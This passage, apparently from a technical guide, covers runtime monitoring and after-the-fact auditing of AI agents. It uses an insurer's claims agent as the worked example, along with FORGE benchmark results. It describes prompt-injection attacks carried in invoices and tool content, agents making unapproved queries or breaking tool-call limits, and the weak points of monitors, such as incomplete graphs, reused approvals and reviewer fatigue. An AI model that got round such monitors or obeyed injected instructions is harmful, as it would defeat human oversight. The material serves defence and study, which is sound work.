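In R2, "in 30 days" could mean any 30-day period or a calendar month. If it means a calendar month, the insurer could make three payments on 31 March and three more on 1 April. The insurer also needs to decide whether failed payments count.

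In R3, someone has to decide what is "untrusted". Only the invoice had this label in the example, but the claim in e1 also came from outside and could contain malicious instructions. If the insurer marks e1 as untrusted, every later event gets the label too. R3 would then block any outside message that draws on personal data, including a letter to the claimant about their own claim.

The remedy is to define each term in writing and test the definition on borderline cases before anyone writes a formula. Whoever is responsible for the policy should decide those cases, so that programmers don't end up making policy by guessing.

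### Missing conditions

A formula can look right and still omit something essential. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić found several examples in DAPRECO, a collection of formulas for most of the GDPR. They converted 966 of its formulas into temporal logic and examined those for seven articles. They work through the formula for Article 7(1), which requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to show that the person gave it.

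The converted formula required proof only if the person consented at the same moment as the organisation processed the data. People normally consent earlier, so the requirement would almost never apply. Adding ONCE before the consent condition fixed this. The formula also used undocumented terms, one of which linked consent to a purpose, although the law links it to the processing itself.

Legal experts had already reviewed this formula. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić suggest that the experts missed its errors because nobody had documented the terms and the original notation handled time in a complicated way. Their own study included no legal experts, though, and they had to reconstruct the meaning of parts of that notation, so they may have misread it in places. They also wrote automatic checks for mistakes such as unused variables, but still overlooked two harmless ones, `eau` and `c`, which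 the corrected formula in their paper declares but uses in none of its conditions.

A good way to find missing conditions is to write short test logs and decide the right verdict for each before running the rule. The table lists such logs and verdicts for R1.

| Test | Verdict the insurer wants | Verdict from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of €1,800, 25 minutes after approval | Allow | Allow |
| Payment of €1,800, 25 hours after approval | Block | Block |
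| Amount changed to €2,800 and back after approval | Block | Block |
| Approval by another AI agent | Block | Block |
| Second payment of €1,800 on the same approval | Block | **Allow** |
| Three payments of €1,000 to one account in a week, without approval | Block | **Allow** |

R1 fails the last two tests. It requires an approval but does not stop the agent from using the same approval twice. It also does not cover payments of exactly €1,000, and R2 allows three of them, so the agent could pay out €3,000 without any approval.

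The insurer could prevent the double payment by using the "approval relied on" field in the payment entry to block any payment that names an approval already used by an earlier payment. Adding "no payment" to the condition before SINCE would block every payment above €1,000, because the condition has to hold up to and including the current event, which is itself a payment. For the split payments, the rule could require approval whenever the total paid to one account in 30 days exceeds €1,000.

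Tests should also include logs in which nothing happens. Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider give the example of a rule that each notification must follow the previous one within 30 days. A system that never sends notifications would comply with this rule.

### Contradictory rules

Suppose the insurer adds a rule that allows emails to registered repair shops. For e8, this rule and R3 would give opposite verdicts. In such conflicts, FORGE lets a denial override any permission. When no rule applies, it uses a default verdict, which the insurer has to choose. Blocking by default is safer, but it stops every action that the insurer forgot to write a rule for.

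This order of priority does not help when one rule requires an action that another forbids. If a new rule requires the insurer to tell the repair shop about a payment within 24 hours, blocking e8 satisfies R3 but may break the new rule. The insurer could resolve the conflict by sending a standard message from separate software that never receives the invoice's text or the medical details. That software would have to get the shop's address from the insurer's own register.

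The insurer can look for contradictions before using the rules. Software can search for cases where one rule allows an action and another denies it, and for redundant rules. Palumbo and colleagues warn that these checks may miss problems in rules that use recursion, as R3 does. For those rules, the insurer should add test logs in which several rules apply to the same event.

### Errors when a language model writes the rules

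A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog or temporal logic, but there is no guarantee that the translation is correct. Palumbo and colleagues list three kinds of error: the model may leave out a requirement, add a rule that the text does not support, or misrepresent a condition. They recommend two checks:

- *Coverage*: does every requirement in the text have at least one matching rule?
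- *Faithfulness*: does the source text justify every rule?

To check coverage, a reviewer can split R1 into its parts (above €1,000, a person, the same amount, within 24 hours, no change since) and look for each one in the formula. If the model left out SINCE, nothing in the formula would match "no change since". To check faithfulness, the reviewer starts from the formula and looks for the basis of each part in the text. If the formula allows payments only on weekdays, the reviewer will find no basis for that restriction.

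Small errors can get past both checks. If the model wrote `< 3` instead of `≤ 3` in R2, the formula would still have a condition for the payment limit, and a hurried reviewer might accept it. But the monitor would then block e7. A test with exactly three payments would reveal the mistake, as long as a person decided the expected verdict from the original text. If the model writes both the rule and the tests, it may make the same error in each.

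## Enforcing rules before a decision takes effect

Once the insurer has tested its rules, it can load them into a monitor that checks each action before it happens. The monitor can't enforce some rules, even when their formulas are correct, because it has no information about future events and controls only part of what happens.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a system run and stop it when its next step would break a rule. It shows that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite point, and no later event can undo the violation. The approval rule, R1, is a safety property. It is broken as soon as €1,800 leaves without approval, and the monitor can prevent this by refusing the payment.

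"The insurer eventually answers every claim" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. After 200 days of silence, the insurer could still answer tomorrow. No log that ends today can prove a violation, so the monitor never has to act.

A deadline determines when a rule is broken. An insurer that must answer within 30 days breaks the rule if the 30 days run out without an answer. Stopping the agent on day 30 would not produce that answer, so the monitor must be able to trigger actions as well as block them.

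For this reason, Hublet and colleagues, in their study of the GDPR, list what a monitor can do about each kind of event. It may be able to observe the event, suppress it or cause it. The insurer's list might look like this:

| Event | Observe | Suppress | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a claimant's data | Yes | Yes, if the database asks the monitor first | Not needed |
| The claimant gives consent | Yes | No | No |
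| The insurer's database deletes the data | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the database accepts deletion commands |
| The fraud model's supplier deletes its copy | Only if the supplier reports it | No | No |

To enforce a rule that data use requires earlier consent, the monitor only has to observe consent and suppress any use without it. A deletion deadline requires more. Suppose the insurer must delete a claimant's data within 30 days of a valid request:

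1. The monitor observes the request and stores its date.
2. If the insurer's ordinary software deletes the data in time, the monitor does nothing.
3. If the deadline is about to pass, the monitor orders the deletion itself.

The last step may fall on a day when nothing else happens in the system, so the monitor needs a clock and must be able to act without a new event as well as in response to one.

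Hublet and colleagues call a rule enforceable if some monitor can guarantee that the system always complies. The rule is transparently enforceable if a monitor can do this by intervening only when the system would otherwise break the rule. Suppose the agent may send data to the fraud model's supplier only if the supplier deletes it within 30 days. A monitor can guarantee compliance by blocking every transfer, but this would also block transfers of data that the supplier would have deleted in time, so the rule is enforceable but not transparently enforceable.

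The insurer could fix this by getting the supplier to accept deletion commands. The monitor could then allow the requests and cause the deletions. Hublet and colleagues list adding capabilities like this as the first repair, before rewriting the rule. Their tool, WhyEnf, can check whether a formula belongs to a class of enforceable rules, but the result depends on the list of capabilities. If the supplier's command is listed as deletion but only hides the data, the tool will still report that the rule is enforceable.

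### How FORGE checks an action

FORGE, the monitor that uses Datalog rules, intercepts actions that agents propose, so it suits R1 to R3 better than it suits deletion deadlines. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) called an earlier version PCAS in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems*, so surveys that mention PCAS are referring to the same project.

For the email in e8, FORGE would do the following:

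1. **Intercept the action.** FORGE adds code around the functions that agents use to call tools, so the email tool can't run yet. It also covers common software libraries for sending web requests, in case a tool contacts a website directly.
2. **Register the history.** A recording service adds the events behind the email to the provenance graph and numbers each update. Suppose the last of these updates is number 57. The request for a verdict then carries that number.
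3. **Wait for the graph to catch up.** Several copies of the checking program run at once, each with its own copy of the graph. A copy that has received only 55 updates waits for the other two.
4. **Assemble the facts.** The program verifies the agent's identity and turns the graph into Datalog facts about the proposed action, its dependencies, earlier messages and tool results.
5. **Evaluate the rules.**
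6. **Release or block the action.** If FORGE releases it, the tool runs and its result joins the graph. If FORGE blocks it, the agent receives an explanation and often a suggestion for what to do instead.

The wait in step 3 prevents a dangerous error. Without it, R3 would let the email through if a copy had not yet received the link between the email and the invoice.

An agent can use the explanation in step 6 to correct a refused action. In a demonstration with a coding assistant, FORGE allowed the agent to publish code only if a security scan had passed after every edit. The agent wrote a search feature with a serious security flaw and tried to publish it. FORGE blocked the attempt and sent the agent an instruction to run the scan, which found the flaw. The agent fixed the flaw and published the code after it passed the required scans. A scan from before the edit would not have counted,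 because the scan's result had to depend on the edited code.

Assuming complete mediation and faithful observation, as described earlier, FORGE guarantees that no action that breaks the rules can take effect. According to Palumbo and colleagues, faithful observation can fail when a function starts several tasks at once and FORGE has no recording code for the messages those tasks send. FORGE may then check an action against an incomplete graph, and waiting doesn't help if the missing messages have no update number.

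The guarantee also doesn't extend to attacks on the monitor itself, or to rules that fail to express what the organisation meant.

### What the experiments found

Palumbo and colleagues tested their system on several kinds of task. The table compares the main results with and without the monitor.

| Test | Runs with and without the monitor | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 4,745 each | 14.1% | 0.9% |
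| AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | 485 each | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Customer service, six selected tasks (PCAS) | 90 each | 48% | 93% |
| Customer service, all 164 tasks | 1,968 each | about 83% | about 86% |
| Drug safety: correct answers | 15 each | 15 | 15 |

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as online banking and travel planning. In the attacked runs, some of the content the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the figures may not apply to newer models. In both columns, the agent also had a simple defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Without this defence or the monitor, 25.2% of attacks succeeded.

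FORGE stopped most of the remaining attacks, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. Most of that loss came from refusals. FORGE refused at least one action in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of those 151. These runs contained no attacks, so most of the refusals were probably false alarms, although some may have stopped the model's own mistakes.

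The 0.9% figure overstates the harm. It represents 43 runs, and in 33 of them FORGE had blocked every harmful call but the benchmark still counted the attempt as a successful attack. In the other ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE never checked because it was not a tool call. An insurer whose agent chats with claimants should send those replies through the monitor too.

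The customer service tests used τ²-Bench, in which a simulated customer asks an airline or a shop for bookings, changes and refunds. The rise from 48% to 93% came from six tasks that the team chose because they tend to provoke rule violations. The later test covered all 164 tasks, with four runs for each of three models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Averaging its published subgroup results gives a much smaller rise, from about 83% to 86%.

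That rise came almost entirely from cases in which FORGE intervened. Where it blocked at least one action for a given airline task and model, average success rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other airline cases, it was 84.8% with or without the monitor. Refusals probably helped here because many stopped real mistakes that the agent could correct, such as adding baggage the customer had not requested.

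Task success is a poor measure of compliance, though. In 17 of the shop runs without the monitor, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, yet 13 of those runs got full marks. FORGE enforces only the rules that someone has written. The benchmark's instructions limited agents to one tool call at a time, but the team had not written a Datalog rule for this. Agents broke this limit in about 34% of the airline turns that involved tool calls, with or without FORGE.

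In the drug safety test, AI agents investigated whether medicines increase or reduce the risk of certain health problems. One agent needed approval before querying a database of drug labels. Without the monitor, it made 40 unapproved queries over 15 runs. With the monitor, FORGE blocked 40 such attempts, and the agent got approval each time before trying again.

The average AgentDojo run took 7.70 seconds with FORGE and 5.93 without it, an increase of about 30%. The drug safety runs took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4, and PCAS added about 20% to the time taken by the six customer service tasks. Much of the extra time came from agents retrying after a refusal.

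### Why the monitor blocks harmless messages

R3 would block the email in e8 even if it said only "Your invoice has been paid," because the rule depends on the email's links, not its text.

The graph can't show whether the diagnosis influenced the email, so R3 blocks every email that could contain a leak, including many that don't.

Over-blocking can also come from a badly written rule. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's policy into Datalog five times, and tested each version with 15 runs on three new tasks. The agent completed 89.3% of the runs, compared with 100% under the team's own rules. Seven of the eight failures were legitimate cancellations that the translated rules blocked. The main error was requiring an approved reason for every cancellation, when the policy required one only for those that relied on travel insurance.

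The team had checked the translated rules against a language model's verdicts on recorded runs, and the rules and verdicts matched every time. But those runs contained no cancellation that the policy allowed, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed. The insurer's test logs should therefore include many actions that the monitor ought to allow.

### Tracking individual values

One remedy is to check where each part of an action came from instead of treating everything in the agent's input alike. Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches on the AgentDojo test, using FORGE to apply both its own more detailed rules and those of FIDES, an earlier system that blocks most consequential actions once the agent has read untrusted content. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks under FORGE's rules and 33.2% under FIDES's. Attack success was similar, at 0.9% and 0.6%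 respectively.

FORGE's more detailed rules allow an agent that has read untrusted content to send a message if the recipient appears in the user's request or the organisation's own records. For some other actions, the rules also check the agent's choice. For example, if the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE finds that file in the file list and blocks the agent from deleting any other.

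Under these rules, FORGE would block e8 because the shop's address came from the invoice. If the agent took the address from the insurer's register instead, FORGE would allow the email. But the rule about recipients would also allow the agent to email the claimant's diagnosis to that address, because it doesn't restrict the email's text.

The insurer could restrict the text to a fixed template, like the standard message suggested earlier, with spaces only for the claim number and payment status. R3 would still block the message, because the payment status depends on e7, which has both labels. Someone would have to decide that the shop may know whether the insurer has paid, and write an exception that removes the labels from that one value. Datalog can express such exceptions, but each one requires a judgement about what is safe to disclose.

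### Checking the text and using probabilities

The monitor can also examine the message itself. In a demonstration with OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, a manager asked whether Alex was free that week. The assistant's first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and stress at work. FORGE checked this reply with a language model and blocked it. For the second attempt, the assistant received only the blocked reply and the reason it was blocked, not Alex's private messages. It then listed the times Alex was free without saying why Alex was busy at other times.

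A language model can miss a subtle disclosure, and a "yes" or "no" answer hides how uncertain it was. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilities instead. In one example, an agent wants to send an outside service information based on two messages. A classifier gives one message a 45% probability of containing company secrets and the other 25%. A monitor that treats anything below 50% as harmless would allow the action. Yet the probability that at least one message contains a secret could be as high as 70%, and would be about 59% if the two were independent.

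Their method calculates the highest risk consistent with the known probabilities. In another example, an agent removes private data from file A, combines the result with file B, and sends it to an outsider. The probabilities are:

- file A contains sensitive data: 0.9
- the removal tool fails: 0.1
- file B contains sensitive data: 0.2

The cleaned version of A is still sensitive only if A was sensitive and the tool failed. The probability of both is at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1. The combined file is sensitive if either part is, so its risk is at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

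If the three facts were independent, the risk would be lower:

- cleaned version of A: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- combined file: 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

Under a rule that blocks anything at 30% or above, the worst-case method blocks this message, while a method that assumes independence allows it. Independence is often a bad assumption. If the removal tool misses a name once, it will probably miss it again on the same file, so running the tool twice leaves the chance of failure near 0.1 instead of reducing it to 0.01.

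Calculating the worst-case risk exactly soon becomes too slow, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it. They tested it on command-line tasks from a set of 197 recorded runs. With a risk limit of 20%, it blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit and no others. The best yes-or-no method missed 28% of the actions it should have blocked. The new method took 221 milliseconds on average.

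The team generated the probabilities at random, left out the most complex tasks, and compared the results with calculated risk values rather than real leaks. The test therefore shows that the fast calculation is accurate, but not that it would prevent more leaks in practice.

For e8, a filter might estimate a 1% chance that the text contains medical details, and the insurer could allow anything below 5%. But the method assumes that attackers can't influence the filter's mistakes, which may not hold because whoever wrote the invoice could include instructions to disguise the medical details. The worst-case risk also adds up over a long history. If a message draws on 50 documents, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the upper limit on the combined risk is 100%, and the monitor again blocks everything.

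### Letting a person release an action

The insurer can send the remaining doubtful messages to a person. In another part of the OpenClaw demonstration, an outside client asked about an unreleased product. FORGE withheld the reply until a company vice-president approved it. The rule required a recorded approval linked to the reply in the provenance graph, so the agent could not get around the rule by rewording its message.

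For e8, the reviewer should see the recipient and the full text, and the approval should apply only to that version. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for a harmless sentence and then send something else. FORGE's airline rules have a similar weakness. They require the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking, but any earlier confirmation in the conversation counts, even if it was about a different booking. Under the shop rules, an earlier confirmation counts only if it was for the same order and the agent's proposal matches the action.

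Human review takes a lot of time if the monitor blocks too many emails. If 10,000 claims each produced one blocked email, reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also warn that frequent requests can cause approval fatigue. A reviewer who has released hundreds of harmless emails may release a harmful one without reading it. The insurer should therefore use templates for routine messages and save human review for unusual ones.

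### Keeping a summary of the history

Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe a monitor that keeps a current state so that it doesn't have to reread the whole log before every action, which would get slower as the log grew. When an agent proposes an action, the monitor computes the resulting state and checks it against the rules. If the new state complies, the action runs and the monitor saves that state. If not, the monitor blocks the action and keeps the old state.

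In the claims example, the state could be the latest approval, the number of payments to the account in the last 30 days, and labels for the agent's conversation.

| After event | Labels | Latest approval | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1: claim | None | None | 2 |
| e2: data read | Sensitive | None | 2 |
| e3: invoice | Sensitive, untrusted | None | 2 |
| e6: approval | Sensitive, untrusted | €1,800 at 10:40 | 2 |
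| e7: payment (allowed) | Sensitive, untrusted | €1,800 at 10:40 | 3 |
| e8: email (blocked) | Sensitive, untrusted | €1,800 at 10:40 | 3 |

The two labels are enough to block e8, but they don't show which data was sensitive or where the untrusted content came from, so anyone who wants to understand the refusal still needs the full log.

The payment count has to come from outside the run. In PCAS's formal definition, the verdict on an action depends only on the action and its causal history. The two earlier payments are not in the causal history of e7, so a monitor that strictly followed this definition would count one payment instead of three. Palumbo and colleagues list better support for time-based rules, including limits on how often something may happen, as future work. For R2, the insurer should keep a separate record of recent payments to each account and share that record among all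 its agents.

Shared records can go wrong when two agents act at once. Suppose an account is limited to three payments and has received two when both agents try to pay it. If the monitor checks both payments before updating the count, it will allow both, and the account will receive four. To prevent this, the monitor has to check the count and reserve a place for the payment in one uninterrupted step. If the bank then rejects the payment, the monitor should release the place. FORGE's shop rules handle failures similarly, since an order locks only after a change succeeds.

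FORGE keeps the whole graph of a session in memory. PCAS updated its conclusions as each event arrived, but the current version uses a different Datalog program that doesn't. Palumbo and colleagues expect such updates to be worth the extra overhead mainly in long sessions. The insurer's sessions would be short, with one conversation per claim.

A summary in memory can disappear if the monitor crashes. If the monitor restarted with every payment count at zero, it could allow three more payments to an account that had already reached its limit. The monitor should therefore restore its state from the log before it allows any action.

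## Checking compliance afterwards from an incomplete record

An insurer with a monitor still has to check past decisions against its rules. It may have adopted a rule only last month, found a payment route that bypassed the monitor, or received a complaint about a decision from last year. An auditor can apply the same formulas to the stored log, but has to treat missing evidence differently. A monitor that finds no approval can block the payment until someone resolves the problem, whereas an auditor reviewing a payment already made has to decide what the missing approval means.

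### Three verdicts instead of two

An audit needs three possible verdicts: the rule was kept, the rule was broken, or the record is too incomplete to tell. An auditor who counts every missing approval as a violation will mistake logging faults for misconduct, while counting missing approvals as compliance lets anyone hide a violation by deleting the entry.

Each condition within a rule can likewise be true, false or unknown. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, combine these values using a standard logic named after the mathematician Stephen Kleene:

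| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Unknown | Unknown | True |
| False | Unknown | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A gap in the log therefore doesn't always prevent a verdict. For example, a €400 payment complies with the approval rule, R1, even without an approval entry.

The audit report should give the totals for compliant, violating and undecidable cases. Suppose an audit of 10,000 payments finds 20 violations and 80 undecidable cases. The true number of violations is between 20 and 100, so a report that mentioned only the 20 would be misleading.

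### Reducing a rule to its open questions

Garg and colleagues designed an algorithm, `reduce`, that checks as much of a rule as the log allows. It returns a residual rule, which contains only what is still open. It works through the formula as follows:

1. If the log settles a condition, replace it with TRUE or FALSE. Otherwise, leave it in place.
2. For conditions joined by AND or OR, do this for each one.
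3. For FORALL, find every matching case in the log, check each one, and join the results with AND. Add a copy of the rule for any further cases that later evidence may reveal.
4. For EXISTS, do the same but join the results with OR, since one suitable case is enough.

Simplification then removes what no longer matters. For example, "TRUE AND X" becomes X, and "FALSE AND X" becomes FALSE.

The paper's example uses the rule about answering a person's request for their own data at the earliest feasible time and within 30 days. Alice asks for her medical record on day 3. The first audit leaves an obligation for someone in the records department to send it by day 33. On day 11, Bob from that department sends her a message. A second audit then leaves three questions for a person:

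- Does the message contain her medical record?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 3?
- Was it infeasible to reply on day 7, the only other recorded day before Bob's message?

The second audit also keeps open the possibility that another message before day 33 could satisfy the rule.

Garg and colleagues proved three properties of the algorithm. One is termination, which means that every run finishes. Termination depends on the limits they place on FORALL and EXISTS, which a quick check of the formula can confirm before the program reads any log.

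Correctness means that the residual rule and the original rule get the same verdict, whatever evidence arrives later. The auditor can therefore continue from the residual rule for as many rounds as necessary. But the proof assumes that new evidence only fills gaps. If an entry turns out to be false, the auditor has to return to the original rule, so the insurer should keep that rule.

Minimality means that the residual rule contains only those conditions from the original rule that the algorithm could not decide from the log. The residual rule may still be longer than necessary. If a rule contained "the shop is registered or the shop is not registered" and the log didn't record whether the shop was registered, the algorithm would keep both parts, although the statement is always true.

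The algorithm handles four kinds of gap:

| Kind of gap | In the claims example | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Whether the wording of the email reveals a diagnosis | A person's judgement |
| Future | Whether the insurer will answer a new claim within 30 days | Time |
| Spatial | Whether the approver was a manager, if only the staff database shows this | Records from the other system |
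| Past | Whether someone changed the amount without leaving an entry | Evidence that no entry is missing |

### R1 without the approved amount

Suppose a software fault removed the amount from e6. The entry still shows that a person approved the claim at 10:40, but not how much they approved. An auditor now runs the algorithm on R1 for the payment in e7.

| Condition | Evidence in the log | Result |
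|---|---|---|
| The payment is above €1,000, so R1 applies | e7 shows €1,800 | True |
| A person approved the claim | e6 names the approver | True |
| The approval came no more than 24 hours before the payment | 25 minutes passed | True |
| Nobody has changed the amount since | No change between e6 and e7 | True |
| The approval was for €1,800 | e6 has no amount | Unknown |

The last four conditions all have to be true. Three of them are, so the residual rule is a single condition:

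```
approved_amount(e6) = 1800
```

The auditor only has to find out whether the person approved €1,800 at 10:40. The link from e6 to the proposal in e5 is good evidence that they did, but the approver may have been able to change the amount before approving. A stored copy of the approval screen would settle the matter. The insurer kept the rule if the screen shows €1,800, but not if it shows €1,500.

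If the insurer has deleted the screen and no other record shows the amount, the rule stays undecidable, as Proposition 1 implies. The approver's memory may help, but the auditor should note that the verdict depends on it.

The question is this narrow only if the insurer writes the approval and its amount as separate conditions. The earlier version of R1 combined them in `approve(p, claim, amount)`. With that version, the program would find no recorded approval of €1,800 and would leave the broader question of whether anyone approved €1,800 in the 24 hours before the payment.

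The log also has to contain every relevant payment, approval and change. Otherwise, the residual rule would also have to cover unrecorded changes and other approvals. If the log is complete up to the time of the audit, with no missing fields, the algorithm finds any violation of a safety property such as R1 at the next audit. If the log might be incomplete, a missing approval doesn't prove a violation, because the approval might be recorded in another system.

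### Applying the method to the HIPAA Privacy Rule

The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how organisations such as hospitals may use and disclose health information. Garg and colleagues had already helped translate its 84 clauses on disclosure into logic. They then estimated how much of each clause their algorithm could check.

| Share of conditions a program could check | Number of clauses |
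|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but less than 80% | 29 |
| Some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

These figures assume that organisations first redesign some of their systems, for instance by using standard message formats. The 84 clauses contain 881 conditions, of which 578 are subjective, so a program could check only 303 (34%) without the redesign. The team estimated that the redesign would make another 402 checkable, for a total of 705 (80%), leaving 176 for people to judge.

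Checking 80% of a clause's conditions may not be enough to reach a verdict. If a clause has five conditions joined by AND and the log shows that four are true, the outcome still depends on the fifth. Only the 17 fully checkable clauses would never need a person's judgement. The estimate also doesn't measure workload, because the team had no data on how often each clause applies. One clause that needs human judgement could account for most of a hospital's disclosures.

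The figures come from counting conditions in formulas, not from auditing a hospital. The technical report left building the software for future work. The conference version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), presents an implementation and evaluation.

Some subjective conditions concern beliefs. For example, a hospital may send a patient's information to the police if it believes the patient's death was suspicious. A log can show that a doctor recorded this belief before the disclosure, but a person has to judge whether the doctor really held it. Other conditions depend on meaning, such as whether the purpose of a message counts as treatment.

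A standard format can make some of these conditions checkable by having the sender label each message with its purpose and contents. But Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a label may not match the text. If the insurer's agent labelled the email in e8 "no medical details", a program that checked only the label would miss a diagnosis in the second paragraph. The insurer should have people check a sample of messages against their labels.

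### Logs that disagree

Combining records from several systems can fill gaps, but it can also produce contradictions. Suppose the insurer's log shows a payment of €1,800 and the bank's statement shows the same payment as €1,850. The proof of correctness doesn't cover this case, because it assumes each fact has only one value.

A cautious approach is to compare the logs one condition at a time and mark a condition as unknown if they give different answers:

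- *Was the payment above €1,000?* Both logs give "yes", so the condition is true.
- *Did the payment match the approved €1,800?* The insurer's log gives "yes" and the bank's gives "no", so the condition is unknown.

We therefore can't tell whether R1 was followed until someone explains the extra €50. The discrepancy wouldn't matter for a rule that depended only on the €1,000 threshold.

The insurer could instead decide which source to trust for each kind of fact, such as the bank for amounts paid and the approval service for approvals. It should make this choice before any dispute, so that nobody can pick whichever source clears the insurer. It should also keep both entries when they disagree, since the disagreement may indicate tampering or a software fault. Agreement between the entries is weaker evidence than it seems if both systems copied the amount from the same message.

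### Entries that arrive late

Different systems may upload their entries at different times, so the auditor can receive the entry for a payment before the entry for its approval. Waiting for all the entries and sorting them by time is the simplest solution, but it lets one slow system delay every verdict, including those the auditor could already reach from the available entries.

In *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) instead represent gaps explicitly. Their monitor starts with a single gap covering all of time. Each new entry fills one point and splits the gap around it. When the monitor determines that nothing happened in part of a gap, it removes that part.

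For R1, with the approved amount restored to e6, the verdict could develop like this:

| Information received | What is still open | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| e7: payment of €1,800 at 11:05 | Whether anyone approved it | Undecidable |
| e6: approval of €1,800 at 10:40 | Whether anyone changed the amount between 10:40 and 11:05 | Undecidable |
| No changes between 10:40 and 11:05 | Nothing | Kept |

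Sequence numbers can provide the last piece of information. If the system that records changes wrote entry 501 at 10:35 and entry 502 at 11:10, it recorded no changes between those times, though it may have missed one.

Once the monitor reaches a verdict of "kept" or "broken", filling the remaining gaps can't reverse it. If the monitor has received entries for four payments to one account within 30 days, the insurer has broken the payment limit, R2, and no late entry can change that. The monitor can't reach a verdict that R2 was kept until no gap could contain another payment.

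If every message eventually arrives, the monitor eventually settles every case in which the rule was kept or broken. If a message is permanently lost, some cases may remain unsettled. In the 2019 tests, Basin and colleagues found that their prototype could handle hundreds to thousands of events per second, depending on the rule. Even at 100 events per second, it could check 10,000 claims with eight events each in less than 15 minutes.

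### Unreliable clocks

The monitor relies on timestamps from each system's own clock, and Basin and colleagues warn that its conclusions may hold only for those timestamps. If the approval service's clock is ten minutes slow, a logically correct check can still give the wrong answer.

The insurer can allow for this if it knows how far its clocks may be wrong. Suppose each clock is within ε of the correct time and the timestamps are d apart. The true interval is between d − 2ε and d + 2ε, because the two errors may point in opposite directions. For a time limit L, the verdict on that condition is:

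- kept, if d + 2ε ≤ L
- broken, if d − 2ε > L
- undecidable, otherwise

If the clocks are accurate to within five minutes, the recorded 25 minutes between e6 and e7 could be anywhere from 15 to 35 minutes. Either way, the approval came first and was well within the 24-hour limit. But if the timestamps were 23 hours and 55 minutes apart, the true interval could be up to 24 hours and 5 minutes, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the approval had expired.

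Clock errors can also hide the order of events. If another system recorded a change to the amount at 10:42, the change may have come before or after the approval recorded at 10:40. A provenance link can settle the order without relying on clocks. If e6 records which version of the proposal the person approved, the auditor can check whether that version included the change.

### A trial on two years of logs

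Basin, Caronni and colleagues (2014) tested after-the-fact checking on a much larger scale in *Scalable Offline Monitoring*. They checked logs from more than 35,000 computers, which together produced about 1 TB of log data a day. The rules covered updates to system settings and access to sensitive resources.

The relevant entries covered two years, numbered several billion and took up 0.4 TB. That was less than 0.1% of everything the computers logged in that time, if they produced about 1 TB a day. A cluster of 1,000 machines checked the entries in a few hours.

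To share the work, the team split the log into slices that separate machines could check. A slice might cover certain users or a particular week. The slices have to meet two requirements:

- A machine must report only real violations.
- At least one machine must report each violation.

These requirements can be hard to meet, because a rule about one user may also depend on what other users did. The paper proves that its slicing methods meet both.

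How the insurer should slice the log depends on the rule. It can check R1 claim by claim, because each payment needs an approval for the same claim. But to check R2, it needs all payments to an account in the same slice. If it sliced the log by claim, four payments to one account for four different claims would end up in four slices, and no machine would detect that the account had exceeded its limit. A slice for March would also have to include the payments from the previous 30 days.

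The trial shows that checking can keep up with very large logs, but it did not test the three-valued approach. It used MonPoly, which treats an event that isn't in the log as one that didn't happen. For example, one rule in the paper limits remote logins to 24 hours. If the login is in the log but the record of the logout is missing, MonPoly will report a violation. The insurer would need to look for gaps in the log before trusting such reports. Basin, Krstić and colleagues describe how MonPoly has since grown into a family of tools for checking stored logs and live events.

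### Identifying an author when the log is gone

Sometimes an auditor has only the finished text, for example when someone has copied it from an agent's output into an email. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues argue that missing and detached logs are a normal part of using agents, so auditors need methods that work without the logs.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested one such method, called implicit execution tracing. It hides a statistical signal in the text:

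1. Each agent has its own secret key, and the auditor keeps a register of the keys.
2. As an agent writes, software slightly changes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a pattern that depends on the key.
3. The auditor later scores each stretch of the text against every key.
4. Where the best match changes from one key to another, the auditor marks a change of author.

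The team tested the method on conversations among four, five or six agents, with three ways of organising their work. Across the nine combinations, it assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The best competing methods, which adapted existing ways of watermarking text, scored about 2 to 7 percentage points lower. In a separate test on maths problems, the hidden signal did not significantly change the agents' accuracy.

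Another experiment was harder. It used records of tasks that had gone wrong, and a language model had to name the agent responsible for the failure. Three ways of prompting the model gave these results:

| Record available | Correct agent named |
|---|---|
| Complete record, with the hidden signal | 33.1% to 54.2% |
| Agents' names removed, with the hidden signal | 21.5% to 24.5% |
| Agents' names removed, without the signal | 0% to 4.2% |

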